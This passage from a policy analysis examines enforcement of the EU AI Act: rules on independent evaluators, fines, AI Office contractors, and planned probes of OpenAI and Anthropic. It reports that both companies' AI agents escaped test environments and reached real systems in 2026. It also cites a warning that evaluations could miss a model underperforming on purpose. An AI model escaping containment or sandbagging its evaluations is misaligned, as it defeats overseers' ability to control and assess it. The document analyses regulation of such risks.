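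The disadvantage is that a lot depends on the Commission's judgement, and the regulation does not require it to publish its reasons for accepting an expert. There is also a legal risk, because the Act requires independence from "any" provider and an implementing regulation cannot lower that standard. A provider challenging a fine could argue before the Court of Justice that an expert with Larkfield's history never qualified. A cautious Commission might avoid that argument by choosing someone with no ties but less experience.

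### What changed after the March draft

The Commission consulted on a draft in March 2026. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* summarises it as covering APIs, source code, model weights and infrastructure, so the draft already included the deep access found in the final text.

Uuk (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. Uuk supported the access rules and the power to switch off logging, citing METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3, where METR had warned that its set-up could not reliably catch a model that was underperforming on purpose. Uuk's main complaint was about the experts' independence. Under the draft, the Commission only had to take experts' ties into account, and experts did not have to declare conflicts of interest.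 By comparison, the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for a drug company in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare interests from the previous five years.

| Uuk's request, April 2026 | Final regulation, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests publicly | They must declare them, but publication is not clearly required |
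| No ties to providers during the appointment | Experts must "remain independent", with no list of forbidden ties |
| From August 2028, automatic exclusion for conflicts of interest in the previous 12 months | No, the Commission weighs each case |
| A 12-month ban on joining a provider afterwards | No |
| A duty to dismiss experts who lose their independence | The Commission may dismiss them |
| Published summaries of the findings | No |
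| Enough time for the complexity and risk of the model | No rule on how long an evaluation lasts |
| Access to versions with and without safety measures | Not mentioned, though the general wording seems wide enough |

Uuk would have been more lenient than the Commission at first. Until 2 August 2028, past ties would not have restricted anyone, so that people could move from the companies into evaluation while qualified candidates were scarce. Larkfield's contract would have been no obstacle in June 2027, but in June 2029 it would have excluded the company if it had created a conflict of interest. This is a sensible way to deal with a shortage that is expected to ease, and the Commission could still adopt something like it.

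The most serious gap is the lack of a ban on experts later working for the company they evaluated. An expert could finish a lenient report in June and start work at the company in July. Negotiating the job during the evaluation would arguably breach the duty to remain independent, but the Commission would have to find out about it. A 12-month ban might deter good candidates who expect to return to industry, but it would be less of a burden than a ban on past ties, because people can plan for it before they accept the appointment.

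Secrecy about results is also hard to defend. Outsiders learned a good deal from METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, even with redactions. The Commission could evaluate a model in much more depth and publish none of the results.

The regulation includes little of what industry had asked for in earlier years. The Commission does not have to try less intrusive kinds of access before deeper ones, so it can ask for a model's weights first if they are appropriate to the purpose.

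### What a refusal could cost

The Commission relies on fines and its power to restrict sales, as it cannot enter a data centre and seize a model. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information or fails to provide access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

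For a small provider with a turnover of €40 million, 3% is €1.2 million, so the €15 million maximum applies. A fine of that size would be 37.5% of its turnover and could bankrupt it. For a large provider with a turnover of €60 billion, the maximum is 3%, or €1.8 billion. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million maximum is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

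These are maximum amounts, and the Commission must keep any fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also take account of commitments made under a code of practice, which gives providers another reason to sign one. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover favours companies that grow very fast. A provider whose turnover rose from €5 billion to €50 billion in a year would face a maximum fine of €150 million, or 0.3% of its current turnover. A company in a close race might accept that fine to keep the regulator from accessing its weights.

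A provider would find a sales ban much harder to ignore. Article 5 of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the law. The Commission can do this only before it formally opens proceedings. Uuk called that limit arbitrary and asked for its removal, without success. The limit does seem strange, because the Commission loses an emergency power when it decides that a case is serious enough to pursue.

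Fines will be slow. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose the fine. Most of its investigative steps restart this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

### The AI Office's staff and contractors

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel began work only two months before the enforcement powers took effect. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, how well monitors can follow what models do, and AI that improves itself. By early December the Commission had not announced any qualified alert, though the rules do not clearly oblige it to publish one.

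The AI Office was still hiring when its powers began. In a July 2026 job notice, the AI Office (2026) sought people with four profiles for supervision and enforcement, including technology specialists to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating models.

Much of the technical preparation has gone to contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender divided into six lots. Five covered particular risks: the four that every signatory of the Code of Practice must consider, and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, enough for a small team but not a permanent laboratory.

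The winners come from the same small field as the companies' own evaluators. The research group FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The Irish Times reported that METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI have contracts on loss of control. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

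These contractors build risk models and tests. An appointment to evaluate a particular provider's model under Article 92 is separate, but the roles may overlap. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, also sits on the scientific panel, although members serve in a personal capacity. If the panel issued an alert on biological weapons, the Commission might want to appoint the people who designed its test for that risk, some of whom might have colleagues who voted for the alert.

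The AI Office is also working on qualification requirements for the external evaluators whom providers choose under the Code of Practice. The European Commission keeps this work separate from the rules for its own experts. The same evaluator could therefore have to meet different tests of independence, depending on whether a provider or the Commission asked for the evaluation.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

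The first cases concern the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents that came to light in the summer of 2026. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the first real test of the EU's rules.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could follow in December or slip to January. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed less, saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Such requests are the first step, and as of 6 December the Commission had not opened an investigation of either company.

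The companies may have a good defence, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, which the exemption appears to cover. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the Act covered the incidents at all. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

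The text of the Act gives the Commission some support. The duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks covers risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have very little effect if the exemption covered everything a company does before release. The exemption also does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but this argument is weaker because the companies meant to run simulations and reached real systems by accident.

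Much may depend on which models were tested and when. If a model was already on sale when it was tested, the exemption for work before release would be difficult to invoke. If it was a prototype the company never released, the lawyers' objection looks strong. If it went on sale after the test, the Commission can argue that a provider that releases a model must account for the risks it took while building it.

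Commission-appointed experts would be of limited use for finding out what happened last summer, because most of the evidence is in transcripts, test configurations and employees' memories. They could do more to determine whether the models now on sale would break out again.
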